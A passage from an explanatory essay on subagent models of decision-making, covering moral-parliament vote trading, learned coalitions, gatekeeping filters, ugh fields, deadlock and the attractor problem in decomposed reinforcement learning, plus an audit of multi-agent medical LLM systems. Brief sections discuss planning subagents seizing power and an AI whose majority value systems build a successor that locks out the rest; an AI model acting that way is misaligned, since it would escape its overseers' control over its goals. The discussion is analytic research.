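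Trading can also do good. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the LessWrong forum, reprints an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the moral parliament with Toby Ord. In the example, a person is 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism. The few utilitarian delegates defer to the egoists on most questions, and in return the person donates part of their income to a cause that is very important under utilitarianism. Without trades, the egoist majority would win every vote. Whether a trade does good on balance depends on how much it harms those outside it. In the table, each proposal destroys more value than it creates, so trades that pass all of them must leave somebody worse off.

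One commenter in the discussion argued that, under unrestricted trading, delegates would present every preference as total support or total opposition to make their concessions look larger. They would also trade away their votes on everything except the question they cared about most. Another commenter replied that the parliament is imaginary, so its designer can simply require delegates to reveal their true preferences. That requirement is harder to enforce on subagents produced by training.

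Trades also need to be enforceable. If delegates vote one after another, whoever receives support first can break its promise when its own turn comes. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* points out that trading largely breaks down if delegates vote in a fixed order and cannot make enforceable contracts. Selling a vote outright would avoid the problem, since the seller would no longer control it. But the price would be odd, because the remaining votes are worth nothing once one side has bought a majority.

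### Coalitions without negotiation

Subagents that cannot make promises, or even detect one another, may still learn to vote together through reinforcement learning. Suppose the action with the most votes wins each evening, and Work always casts its 4 votes for the essay. Rest votes for either a nap or a film, and Caution votes for either tidying up or the film. Only the film can beat the essay, and only if both Rest and Caution vote for it.

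At first each of the two subagents votes for the film half the time, so they watch it on 25 per cent of evenings. Suppose both find the film rewarding, and each film evening raises each subagent's probability of voting for it again by a fifth of the gap between its current probability and 100 per cent. Evenings spent on the essay give them no reward and leave the probabilities unchanged. One film raises each probability to 60 per cent and the chance of another film to 36 per cent. After five films that chance is about 70 per cent, and after ten it is about 90 per cent.

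Rest and Caution form a coalition because the rule rewards votes only when they win, and these two can win only when they vote for the same option. Rest has learned nothing about Caution. It may even prefer a nap to a film, but a nap can't win against Work's 4 votes, so learning never strengthens Rest's habit of voting for it.

A similar effect can occur if the rule changes voting weights instead of votes. Suppose the agent receives a single reward for each action, and every subagent that voted for the action gains weight if the reward is high. A subagent that is always outvoted then gains no weight, even if its proposals would have earned higher rewards, because the agent never tries them. The existing majority gains weight with every success and becomes harder to outvote.

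Other learning rules discourage coalitions. In the robot Humphrys built, a subagent that loses a lot by being overruled raises its bid until it gets control. Because the highest single bid wins, subagents can't combine their bids against a third. That protects a minority with a lot at stake, but it also means that two subagents that would each lose 3 give way to one that would lose 4. So whether training tends to produce coalitions depends a good deal on how it assigns credit, and the film example shows only that one simple rule can produce them.

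### Random votes and agreements made in advance

Bostrom and Ord proposed to counter majority blocs by having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the votes, a procedure called proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

The essay shows how the pretence could help. Suppose that Rest and Caution plan to cast their 5 votes for "rest", against 4 from Work for "write now". If Rest knows that the majority always wins, it expects the full 10 points that resting is worth to it, and it has no reason to settle for a short session worth 6. If it believes in the lottery, it expects only 5/9 of 10, or about 5.6. Work expects 4.4 and Caution 3.6. The short session is worth 6 to Work, 6 to Rest and 5 to Caution, so all three now prefer it. (Caution would have preferred it to resting anyway, by 5 to 4.)

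The trick works only if the delegates never discover it. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would eventually see through it, but argue that we can stipulate that members of an imaginary one don't. Subagents that learn from experience are more like members of a real parliament. If the lottery were genuine, a side with 4 of the 9 votes would have only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of losing ten times in a row. After losing on ten consecutive evenings, Rest would have good reason to stop making concessions.

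The delegates' belief in the lottery can also split a majority. Suppose 84 of 100 delegates consider option X terrible, but divide their votes equally among six slightly different alternatives, giving each 14. The other 16 delegates vote for X. The 84 have no reason to unite behind one alternative, because they think X has a 16 per cent chance whatever they do. X then wins because it has the most votes. A reply in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggests voting on only two options at a time, or letting each delegate approve as many options as it likes.

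The discussion also considers agreements that delegates make before they know which decisions will come up. It starts from a case with a single decision, where one theory has slightly more delegates, and they very mildly prefer an option that the other theory's delegates consider a disaster. The majority gets its way because there is no later vote it could trade for. If the delegates had to agree on a policy beforehand, without knowing which side they would be on, they might agree that the side with the mild preference should give way.

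Whether a subagent would sign depends on what it expects to get otherwise. In the ten-hour example, suppose that each pair is equally likely to form a coalition and split the time evenly. Each subagent then has a two-in-three chance of getting five hours and a one-in-three chance of getting none. On average it gets three hours and twenty minutes, which is what an equal division would guarantee. It gains by signing if constant renegotiation wastes time, or if its first few hours matter more to it than the rest. But a subagent that expects to be in every winning coalition would lose by signing, because it would get three hours and twenty minutes instead of five hours.

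The same difficulty arises when a majority can make exclusion permanent. One commenter imagines an AI system that has several competing value systems and is building a more powerful successor. A majority of the value systems could vote for a successor that represents only themselves. Participants at two workshops in Boston looked for a voting system that reliably prevented this, but the commenter reports that "nothing we tried worked". Someone replying in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls such a vote almost equivalent to irreversibly forming a majority bloc, and suggests that members promise in advance not to vote for such proposals, but concedes that a member that expects the first chance to lock out its opponents might refuse.

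### Do subagents that plan ahead take power?

Some proponents of shard theory expect the influences, or shards, that plan ahead to take power from those that only react.

A subagent that can plan can shut out a rival by keeping the agent away from whatever activates that rival. Suppose Rest is just a habit that the sight of the sofa triggers, and that Caution votes with it at home. Work will then lose every evening by 5 votes to 4. If Work can plan, it can foresee this and propose at breakfast that the person go straight to the library after work. Rest is inactive at breakfast, so Work outvotes Caution by 4 to 2. The library has no sofa, so Rest doesn't vote there either, and Work controls the evening with the same weight as before. A planner can find this strategy before the agent has ever tried it, whereas a habit could acquire a similar one only if the agent happened to try it and found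 it rewarding.

However, the argument assumes that Work has enough votes when it acts. If the quota is 8 and Caution blocks anything unfamiliar, the trip to the library won't pass, however far ahead Work plans. Work's plan also doesn't remove the habit. Unless something in the library changes Rest's response to the sofa, Rest will win again on the first evening at home.

Foresight can also protect the weaker subagents. Suppose Work has 4 votes, Rest has 3 and Caution has 2, and any two can vote to expel the third, after which the remaining two decide by majority. If Work and Rest expel Caution, Work has 4 of the 7 remaining votes and no longer needs Rest. In every such pair, the smaller partner loses all its power after the expulsion. If it looks one step ahead, it should therefore refuse, unless it wants much the same things as the larger partner or can secure more votes first. A subagent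 that considers only the present vote might agree. Planning would therefore help a single ambitious subagent most when the others cannot plan.

On a common version of shard theory, however, most shards do no planning of their own. They bid for the attention of a shared planner, using whatever tactics have worked before. Any shard that had learned to influence the planner, even a quite simple one, would then benefit from its foresight. The film example also shows habits excluding another subagent without any planning. It seems right that planners can take power, but whether they will depends on the decision rule, on what the other subagents can foresee, and on who controls the planner. The case that they will rests on arguments, not on experiments that measured such a takeover.

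### Groups of language models

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) audited 14,400 cases in which several "specialists" run by language models discussed a medical question and a further step combined their views into one answer. It tested six such systems on six sets of questions, half based on text and half on medical images. Automated auditors, whose judgements experts had validated, checked each step for particular failures.

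The auditors counted a minority as suppressed only if it had the correct answer and the combining step kept the majority's wrong one. In one case, a radiology specialist noticed that a patient's ventricles were enlarged, but two others read them as normal and the system adopted their reading. Suppression occurred in 5.11 per cent of cases. The rate was below 4 per cent when the system combined the first round of answers, and between 17 and 19 per cent in the second and third rounds.

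That rise may come from which cases reach a third round, rather than from longer discussion making suppression more likely. If most of them are cases on which the specialists still disagree, there are more minorities to suppress. The figure also leaves out the times when a majority rightly overruled a mistaken minority, so it can't show whether following the majority does more harm than good. Discussion seemed to change little, since at least one specialist repeated its initial view in 98.42 per cent of cases.

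The combining step did not always follow the majority. In 28.76 per cent of cases it accepted a view because of the specialist's role, without checking the evidence. For one pelvic scan, two specialists stood by one answer, but the system chose another because the specialist labelled "Radiology" preferred it, even though nobody had explicitly given that label extra weight.

The specialists were also less independent than their number suggests. In the first version of the study, which covered 3,600 cases, Gu and colleagues used the same model for all the specialists on text questions. False agreement from weaknesses the models shared made up 19.7 per cent of the classified failures, compared with 5.9 per cent for the suppression of useful minority views. Three copies of one model can form a majority without coordinating, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

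All the specialists shared the goal of answering the medical question correctly, so the study tests how a group combines opinions, not what happens when its members want different things. Better evidence could in principle have persuaded the two specialists who misread the scan, whereas Rest and Caution may know that the essay is due and still vote against writing it.

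## How can an action be blocked without being considered?

The radiology specialist that noticed the enlarged ventricles lost the argument, but its reading was at least discussed. Some actions are never discussed at all. An action may be missing from the options because no subagent proposed it, because a subagent removed it, or because it has a feature that some subagent rejects wherever it appears. In each case, an observer would see only that the agent doesn't take the action, but the remedies are different.

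### Actions that nobody nominates

Suppose Work, Rest and Caution each nominate only their favourite action, and the arbiter compares the nominations two at a time by majority vote. Resting beats writing now by 5 votes to 4. It also beats doing nothing by 3 to 2, because Work values both at 0 and abstains, so the person rests. The short session would have beaten resting by 6 votes to 3, but no subagent nominated it.

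No subagent opposed the short session either. All three rank it second, so it would have reached the ballot if each had nominated two actions.

Subagents that nominate only their favourite action leave out information they already have. Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that a subagent trained by reinforcement learning learns a value for each action, and that these values show where it can compromise and where it can't. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) contrasts his own W-learning, in which subagents offer only their favourites, with rules that search every action. One such rule calculates how far each action's value falls short of the favourite's for each subagent, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

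For the essay, the short session leaves Work and Rest each 4 short and Caution 1 short, so its largest shortfall is 4. Writing now, resting and doing nothing each leave some subagent 10 short. If the arbiter could see only those three nominations, they would tie under this rule.

The voting robots avoided the problem because every module voted on every steering command, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). In Rosenblatt's example, one module gave its highest vote to a curve of 0.040 and another to driving straight ahead. The weighted total was highest at 0.035, which was neither module's first choice, because both gave it reasonable support. After some smoothing, the vehicle received a command for 0.033.

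Searching for compromises has drawbacks. Humphrys notes that the subagents need to share one set of actions, because otherwise a subagent can't predict how an unfamiliar action will affect it and has to wait and see. He also warns that an agent that always compromises will never finish anything.

His experiments don't show how much compromise helps. In a simulated house robot with several competing goals, his best method scored 18.2, compared with 6.3 for a single learner and 8.6 for a program he wrote by hand. That method chose only among the subagents' favourite actions. He did not test the rules that search for compromises in this simulation, so they might have done better or worse.

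People seem able to weigh compromises sensibly when somebody offers them. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports on people choosing between conflicting moral values. Of the 1,237 who chose compromises, 85 per cent were perfectly consistent in at least one version of the problem, meaning that their choices never contradicted one another about which option was better. But these people were shown the compromises, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would have thought of them unprompted.

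### Gatekeepers

A subagent can also remove a proposal that another subagent has made. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz studied the equivalent in government. They argued in 1962 that power lies partly in keeping questions from coming up, since a group that can do this doesn't need to win a vote. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an established policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, expect no one to support him, or assume that his proposal would get lost in the procedure. The minutes would show no dispute about the policy.

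Legislative committees often have a formal version of this power, because a bill may not reach the full chamber unless the committee sends it there. A committee may hold back even a bill it likes if it expects the chamber to amend it. To see why, suppose every proposal about the essay has to pass Caution before the others can vote on it, and the person could also email the tutor to ask for an extension.

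| | Work (4 votes) | Rest (3 votes) | Caution (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short session | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Ask for an extension | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 6 |

All three subagents prefer asking for an extension to doing nothing. But once the essay is up for discussion, Work and Rest can replace the request with a short session, by 7 votes to 2. Caution values the short session at 5 and doing nothing at 6, so it keeps the essay from being discussed, and the agent does nothing instead of asking for the extension.

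If the others could not amend the proposal, Caution would let it through. Some legislatures have a procedure like this, called a closed rule, which bars amendments to a bill. The example also requires Caution to foresee what the others would do. A gatekeeper without foresight would remove only what it disliked and let the request for an extension through.

### Objections to a feature

Caution could reject anything that another person might read and judge, without examining each proposal. That rule would exclude writing now, the short session, the email to the tutor and a rough outline for a friend, as well as ideas that nobody has had yet.

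The agent may never even formulate some of these actions. Suppose it builds plans in four steps, with ten options at each step, which makes 10,000 possible plans. If Caution rejects "open the essay" as a first step, the planner drops the 1,000 plans that begin this way without constructing any of them. One of them might be to open the essay, write a page, and delete it before anyone reads it. Caution would not object to that plan if it evaluated the whole thing.

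The robots had a milder form of this problem. One of their route planners gave the lowest possible vote, −1, to any turn that led off its map, the same vote it gave to a turn from which the vehicle could not reach the goal. The other modules' votes could outweigh this one. If the same objection had been applied as a filter, which removes proposals before they reach the arbiter, the vehicle would have been confined to places already on the map.

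Writers on the LessWrong forum use the term *ugh field* for a group of thoughts that a person has learned to turn away from because having them was unpleasant. Suppose opening the essay once led to an hour of shame about a poor draft. Next time, the person opens the file, feels uneasy and closes it, and the relief rewards closing it. After a while the sight of the folder brings on the unease, and later the word "essay" in a calendar is enough. The person turns away earlier each time, until no plan for the essay can form. By then the person avoids short sessions too, even if none ever went badly. The term comes from self-reports, though psychologists have long known that animals learn to avoid a cue that predicts something unpleasant.

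Several mild filters can add up to a severe one. If an agent has ten independent filters and each passes 80 per cent of proposals, only about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) pass all ten. If the agent thinks of 100 actions and only two would really help, the chance that at least one of them passes all ten is about 20 per cent.

How many proposals get through depends on whether the filters are independent. If all ten reject the same proposals, 80 per cent still get through, but five filters are enough to stop everything if no two reject the same proposal. In a weighted sum, by contrast, ten mild dislikes would lower an action's score, but strong support from other subagents could still get it chosen.

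### Protectors and the case of Eric

Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a planning subagent that looks for the best thing to do, and protectors that act as gatekeepers for its plans. The account borrows from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a set of parts. A protector objects to features of a plan that resemble a past disaster, and its bids carry enough weight to overrule the planner. The planner has no direct access to the protector's goals, so it can't easily work out which change would make a plan acceptable.

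Sotala's example is Eric, who grows up learning that disagreeing with people is unsafe. He develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever they ask. As an adult he takes on far too much, but saying no still feels dangerous, so another protector starts to keep him out of situations where people might ask him for things. He still makes too many promises, and eventually a third protector brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him a socially acceptable reason to break them. He keeps saying yes and apologising afterwards, and in the end people stop asking him to do anything important.

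Eric's mind never tries the one solution an outsider might suggest, turning some requests down, because each new protector deals with the harm done by the others and leaves the original ban in place. Sotala calls the result a "spaghetti tower", another writer's term for a system built by piling one fix on another. He thinks such towers work well enough for most people, but less well in very stressful surroundings or when a person's circumstances change and the old protectors no longer suit them. One protector may then set off another until there is hardly any room left for planning.

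Eric is an invented case, and his story also makes sense without protectors. He learned that refusing is dangerous, and later that seeing people leads to requests. The account also risks explaining too much. Sotala says that behaviour that looks incoherent may be coherent for the system as a whole, because some protector expects the alternative to be terrible. Almost any failure to change would fit that description unless there is a separate way to tell that a protector is involved.

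### Telling a block from an oversight

The agent's own experience is a poor guide to whether an action was blocked this way. The arbiter records a score when a proposal loses a vote and a refusal when one is vetoed, but it has no record of a proposal that a filter removed before it arrived. The person at the desk doesn't remember turning down the short session, because the idea never came to mind or did so only for a moment.

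One test for a block is to suggest the missing action. Sotala imagines doing his daily chores in an inefficient order. If somebody pointed out a quicker one, he would probably say "oh" and switch. But a person with a block may agree that the suggestion is good and still carry on as before.

Carrying on does not prove that there is a block, however. The old behaviour may be a strong habit, or the suggestion may have reached the vote and lost. Changing the action itself gives more information:

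| Why the agent did not act | Somebody suggests the action | The action becomes more rewarding | The action loses the disliked feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody nominated it | The agent takes it if it can win the vote | No change, unless it becomes some subagent's favourite | Usually no change |
| A filter removed it | No change | No change | The agent can now take it |
| It lost the vote | No change | It wins once the reward is high enough | It wins if the change gains enough support |

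For instance, the person could test whether Caution is objecting to readers by writing on paper and tearing it up afterwards. If the writing then comes easily, while a larger reward for the finished essay made no difference, a filter is the most likely explanation. An engineer can test a computer program more directly by switching off the filter and running the same decision again.

Removing an objection to a feature should also free a whole group of actions at once, whereas filling a gap in someone's knowledge adds one action at a time. A reader commenting on *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* describes something like this. In early 2018, a crippling fear or shame that had stopped the reader from doing almost anything suddenly lifted, and the wish to watch television, read manga and play video games almost disappeared. This is one person's recollection, and recovery from depression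 could look much the same.

### Getting actions back onto the ballot

If no subagent proposes good options, one part of the agent can generate them while other parts judge them. In one version of the robot system that Rosenblatt describes, modules can rate possible states of the world instead of voting on actions. A module can then support an action it would never have proposed, as long as another part of the system predicts the action's outcome.

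A person could get a similar effect by asking a friend to list ways to make progress on the essay. Making the list without help may not work as well, because an ugh field would interfere with the listing too.

An agent can't evaluate every possible action, though. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* defends restricting the choice to actions that suit the current context, because this makes control much simpler. It argues that for a complex agent, keeping every action open may not be worth the extra difficulty of control. A sensible compromise might be to search widely only when the usual options keep failing.

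Recording rejected proposals would deal with the missing refusals. But if 100 proposals go through the ten filters in order, and each filter rejects a fifth of those that reach it, the first rejects 20 and the tenth about 3, because few are left by then. A record of which filter stopped each proposal would make the first look about seven times as strict as the last, although they are equally strict. To compare them fairly, an engineer would have to run every filter on every proposal. Even a full record would omit the 1,000 plans that the planner never built.

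People have no such record, but they can learn to notice some of the moments when they turn away. Sotala mentions habit-change programmes that begin with several weeks of just noticing when the old habit starts.

A third remedy is to require each objection to name the harm it predicts. If a subagent objects that "Somebody will see a bad draft" instead of just "Not the essay", the planner can infer that a private draft might be acceptable, and the arbiter can estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be. Therapists who use Internal Family Systems do something similar. In the British Psychological Society interview *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, a practitioner describes approaching the protectors first. The therapist asks what they are protecting and negotiates permission to go further, rather than telling them to stop.

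Naming the harm also makes it possible to test the prediction, which a block otherwise prevents. Suppose Caution predicts that showing someone a draft will be worth −10, when it would actually be worth 2. If each experience moved the prediction a fifth of the way towards the actual result, nine experiences would make it positive. While the filter blocks the action, the agent has no such experiences, and the prediction stays at −10.

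*Resolving internal conflicts requires listening to what* proposes resolving such conflicts by finding the fear behind them and then providing evidence that the feared event won't happen. Its simplest example is exposure therapy for phobias, in which people learn that the thing they fear is much less dangerous than they had believed. Exposure therapy is well established for phobias, but this is weaker evidence that the method would work for every internal conflict, since the fear behind other conflicts may be harder to identify and test.

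### When the block is right

Some feared events do happen. Suppose an action gains 2 on 99 occasions out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other. Its average value is about −8, so the filter should block it. But there is a 91 per cent chance that nine trials in a row will go well, and nine good trials were enough to reverse Caution's prediction. An agent that tested this aversion in the same way would probably unlearn it and suffer the large loss later.

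An aversion may also be correct even though the subagent that has it can't say what harm it prevents. Someone who once fell ill after eating a certain food may still dislike the smell after forgetting the illness. If the arbiter ignores every objection that comes without a reason, it will ignore this one along with Caution's fear of readers. If it demands a reason, a subagent that can produce plausible ones may prevail more often than one with better grounds.

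Sotala argues more generally that most new responses to a situation are likely to be wrong, so when the brain is uncertain it is reasonable to fall back on what has worked before. The passage from Minsky that he reprints gives a reason the planner should not be able to switch off a block at will. If the Work agency could turn off Sleep, we would soon wear out our bodies, and we would not get through a day if any one agency could take control of the rest.

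An unexplained objection could therefore lead the agent to look more closely at the action instead of deciding either way. If the worst plausible outcome is minor and reversible, the agent can try the action on a small scale. Spending fifteen minutes on a draft that nobody else can open would be a reasonable trial, because Caution loses little if its fears turn out to be justified. Emailing the draft to the whole department would test the same fear, but it couldn't be undone.

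## How can disagreement stop the agent from acting at all?

An agent can do nothing even when a good action is among the proposals. The simplest reason is that no proposal gets enough votes. But an agent can also stall when it has no quota or vetoes and its arbiter just adds up the subagents' values, because the subagents' forecasts may make waiting look better than every useful action.

### Deadlock

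A *deadlock* is a state in which no proposal can pass, even though most subagents want something to change. Suppose any plan for the essay needs 8 of the 9 votes. Work and Rest both prefer the short session to doing nothing, so the short session gets 7 votes and fails. The agent does nothing, which only Caution wanted. Doing nothing would get only 2 votes, but it doesn't need any because it is the default action.

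A deadlock therefore leaves the default in place, whatever it is. Suppose the person has already arranged to meet a friend for a short writing session, which will go ahead unless an alternative gets 8 votes. None has more than 4, so the same three subagents with the same quota now produce the short session.

Evenly matched blocs can deadlock even under simple majority rule. If one of Caution's votes is transferred to Rest, Work and Rest have 4 votes each and Caution has 1. If Work then votes for the essay, Rest votes for a nap and Caution abstains, each side is one vote short of the 5 it needs.

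The blog post *Deadlock in the Parliament of the Self* describes what this might feel like. A person has to write an email asking for help. Part of the person knows the request is reasonable, and another part is terrified of bothering people and looking incompetent. The person writes a greeting and two sentences, then stares at the draft for an hour. This is worse than deciding not to send the email, because the person neither sends it nor gets the evening off.

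The post also suggests why neither side gives way. Each may think something essential is at stake, nobody knows how the recipient will react, and earlier attempts to push through may have taught the resisting side to resist harder. This account comes from one person's introspection, and the post presents the parliament as a useful way of thinking, without claiming that minds work this way.

### Waiting for a future that cannot happen

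An *attractor* is a state that the agent prefers to stay in because each subagent, forecasting egocentrically as described earlier, wrongly expects to get its own way next.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has two goals and can achieve only one. Suppose the person can spend the last free evening of the week on the essay, which is worth 1 to Work, or on a film, which is worth 1 to Rest. The person can also put off the choice for one step without penalty. The *discount factor*, γ, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 one step away is worth 0.9 now.

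Starting the essay scores 1, because Work gets 1 and Rest gets nothing. Starting the film also scores 1. If the agent waits, Work expects to start the essay at the next step and reports 0.9, while Rest expects to start the film and also reports 0.9. The arbiter adds these up and gets 1.8, so the agent waits. The scores are the same at every later step, so the agent keeps waiting and never starts the essay or the film.

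Each subagent correctly predicts what it could get if it were in charge, but the two forecasts should not be added together, because the essay and the film cannot both happen. The correct value of waiting is 0.9, which is less than 1.

With rewards of r₁ and r₂ and a discount factor of γ, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than the larger reward. If the rewards are equal, it waits at any discount factor above 0.5. At 0.9, it waits even if one goal is worth 8 and the other 1, since waiting scores 8.1. Adding goals makes the problem worse. With five equal goals, of which the agent can achieve only one, it waits at any discount factor above 0.2.

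The same thing can happen with the original four actions, where the forecasts came to 82 and the best action to 52. If the agent can put off that choice without penalty, it will do so at any discount factor above about 0.63.

### The three fruits

An agent can get stuck in this way even if it could eventually achieve all its goals. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent stands against a wall to its south. Three fruits are each two squares away, one to the north, one to the east and one to the west. Each fruit has its own subagent, and the agent cannot move diagonally. A fruit is worth 1 if the agent can reach it on its next move, and every extra move multiplies that by γ, so each fruit is worth γ at the start.

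If the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is and loses one move. Each subagent then reports γ², and the total is 3γ². If the agent goes north, the northern fruit's subagent reports γ. The other two fruits are now three squares away, so their subagents report γ³ each, and the total is γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9, walking into the wall scores 2.43 and going north scores 2.358. East and west score the same as north, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. This happens at any discount factor γ between 0.5 and 1.

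All these scores are too high. An agent that collected the fruits one after another would reach them after 2, 6 and 10 moves, which is worth γ + γ⁵ + γ⁹, or about 1.88. Waiting one move first would reduce that to 1.69. The egocentric forecasts overestimate the value of waiting more than the value of moving.

Choosing at random between equally good actions does not help, because the arbiter's scores are not equal. Occasional random moves help only a little. Suppose one takes the agent north, next to a fruit. Eating the fruit scores 1 + 2γ⁴, or 2.31, because the other two fruits would then be four squares away. Going back to the wall scores 3γ², or 2.43, so the agent goes back without eating. Enough random moves in a row would eventually reach a fruit, but only by overriding the arbiter's choice each time.

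An agent can also keep acting without finishing anything. Laroche and colleagues point out that the single state can be replaced by a set of similar states, with an action that moves the agent at random among them. The person with the free evening might open the essay file, make tea, look up the film and tidy the desk. Each of these leaves both the essay and the film possible, so each can score higher than starting either one.

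### When attractors can form

Laroche and colleagues define an attractor as a state in which

highest value of (sum of w × Q) < γ × sum of w × (that subagent's highest Q)

where w is a subagent's weight and Q is the value it puts on an action. The left side is the score of the agent's best action, leaving out staying put. The right side is the score that staying put would get. They prove that a state is an attractor exactly when the agent would choose to stay there if it could. If no action allows it to stay, as when the person's only options are to start the essay or start the film, the state is still an attractor by this definition but the agent leaves it anyway.

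Attractors cannot form if every subagent is *progressive*, meaning that no action is worse for it than losing one turn. The arbiter's total for each action is then at least as high as its total for a lost turn, so staying put can never score highest. Laroche and colleagues suggest that this may hold in scheduling when each subagent is responsible for the progress of one job, because working on one job only delays the others.

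The fruit subagents are not progressive. After a step north, the western fruit is worth γ³, or 0.73, to its subagent, compared with γ², or 0.81, after a lost turn. Work and Rest are not progressive on the last free evening either, because starting the film ends any chance of writing the essay.

A low enough discount factor γ also rules out attractors, provided that the agent can undo any action with another and no reward is negative. The agent can take the action whose supporters value it most in total. B is that total, and R is the total value that the other subagents put on their own favourite actions. Taking the action delays the others by at most two steps, one to make the move and one to undo it, so it scores at least B + γ²R. Staying put delays every subagent by one step and scores γ(B + R). The action is therefore at least as good as staying put whenever B is at least γR.

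No other action has more than B behind it, so R can be at most B times the number of other actions. This gives a safe limit:

γ ≤ 1 / (number of actions − 1)

For an agent that can move in four directions, the limit is 1/3. If it can stay put only by walking into a wall, one of the four actions has no supporters, and the limit rises to 1/2, as in the fruit example.

A limit this low makes the agent short-sighted. A fruit ten moves away is worth 0.39 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.0003 at γ = 0.4. Avoiding attractors guarantees only that the agent keeps making progress on something while it can, not that its plans are optimal.

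### Better forecasts

Another remedy is to change what the subagents assume about the next action. Laroche and colleagues compare egocentric planning with two alternatives. Under *agnostic* planning, each subagent assumes that every action is equally likely. Under *empathic* planning, it predicts what the arbiter will actually choose. For the essay and the film, at γ = 0.9, the scores are:

| Planning method | Assumption about the next action | Score for waiting | Score for acting |
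|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | This subagent will choose it | 1.80 | 1 |
| Agnostic | Essay, film and waiting are equally likely | 0.86 | 1 |
| Empathic | The arbiter will choose it | 0.90 | 1 |

Both alternatives get the agent moving. Agnostic planning does so by making the subagents pessimistic, since each thinks it is as likely to lose the evening at the next step as to get it. This pessimism causes trouble near danger. On a narrow bridge where half the possible moves lead over the edge, an agnostic subagent would put the chance of surviving five moves at 1 in 32, even though the arbiter would never choose to step off, so the agent would avoid the bridge whatever was on the other side.

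In empathic planning, each subagent predicts what will actually happen. Laroche and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal if every subagent can see the whole situation. But designers often divide a task so that each subagent can ignore most of it. A subagent that sees only its own fruit cannot tell when the arbiter will turn away to avoid a ghost, so it has to guess, and optimal behaviour is no longer guaranteed.

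Laroche and colleagues tested all three methods on Pac-Boy, the maze game with about 10²⁸ states. The maze has 75 places where a fruit may appear, each with a 50 per cent chance. The agent gets 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 whenever one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. A game ends when no fruit is left or after 300 steps. There was one subagent for each fruit and one for each ghost. Each fruit subagent knew only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was still there. The agents trained for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps and played 80 test games after each round. Perfect play would average 37.5 points, and an agent that moves at random scores about −80.

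With egocentric planning and γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stopped. It moved only when a ghost came close, and it dodged perfectly. In Laroche and colleagues' score curves, it did barely better than a simple single learner with the same information. The agent had learned to move and avoid ghosts, so its failure to collect the fruit fits the attractor explanation well.

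Lowering γ to 0.4 made the same egocentric agent nearly optimal, because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. Empathic planning was also nearly optimal at γ = 0.9, although it struggled somewhat with the last few fruits. Agnostic planning did worse and rarely collected all the fruit.

The short-sighted agent performed badly when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. At γ = 0.4, a fruit six moves away is worth only about 0.01, the size of the smaller noise they tested. Empathic planning performed better even with noise ten times as large.

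Egocentric planning's one real advantage is that its forecasts are easy to learn. In a separate test on a small grid with five fruits, a neural network had to learn the value of each position from 1,000 examples. With so few examples, it played better after learning the egocentric values than the correct ones, although the correct values would have led to better play if learned perfectly. The egocentric values lost this advantage as γ approached 1 and attractors formed.

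These results build on Q-decomposition, Russell and Zimdars's method of adding up subagents' values. Their Sarsa subagents make much the same forecasts as empathic ones, and their Q-learning subagents are egocentric. Russell and Zimdars already knew that egocentric forecasts do some harm, and the 2017 work showed that such forecasts could make the agent stop altogether. Russell and Zimdars also found that subagents can sometimes work with a much smaller description of the task, so the trade-off between accurate forecasts and simple subagents is not always severe.

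Later researchers still accept this diagnosis. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with tasks with a strict order of priority, mentions both the attractor and what Russell and Zimdars called the "illusion of control". It describes learning from the arbiter's actual choices as the remedy for both.

### Indecision and strategic delay

The attractor resembles Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty, cannot choose between food and water, and dies. A coin toss or a slight increase in thirst would break the donkey's tie, but neither remedy would help the person with the essay and the film. If the essay became worth 1.5, waiting would score 2.25, and the person would still wait. Present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate moment, plays no part because the agent discounts every step at the same rate.

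Delay can also be deliberate. In 1991 the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen used a model that game theorists call a war of attrition to explain why governments put off economic reforms that everybody agrees are needed. Somebody has to bear most of the cost, so each group holds out in the hope that another will give in.

Suppose Work and Rest agree that the overdue tax form has to be done, and that one of them must give up an evening to do it. The one that gives up its evening loses 6 and the other loses 2. Both also lose 1 for each day of delay. A subagent that holds out for one more day loses 1 but is 4 better off if the other gives in, so holding out is worthwhile whenever the chance of that is above 25 per cent. Both may think the chance is higher than that, in which case both wait and the form doesn't get done.

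In Alesina and Drazen's model, each side is unsure how much the delay is hurting the other. If both knew, the side bound to give in first would do so at once to avoid the wait. The side that suffers more eventually concedes, which ends the delay. An attractor, however, can last forever, because an egocentric subagent never learns from waiting that it won't be in charge next.

A war of attrition also requires subagents that can anticipate one another. The fruit subagents in Pac-Boy don't model one another, so they can't be holding out for a concession. For the person who has not written the essay, though, the two kinds of delay could look the same. One could tell them apart by making each further day of waiting worse for one side only. That side should give in sooner in a war of attrition, but in an attractor the change matters only if it brings the total score for waiting below the score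 for acting.

### Stalls among language models

Several studies from 2026 describe groups of language models that get stuck. In most of these studies, the members had compatible goals, so conflicting goals did not cause this.

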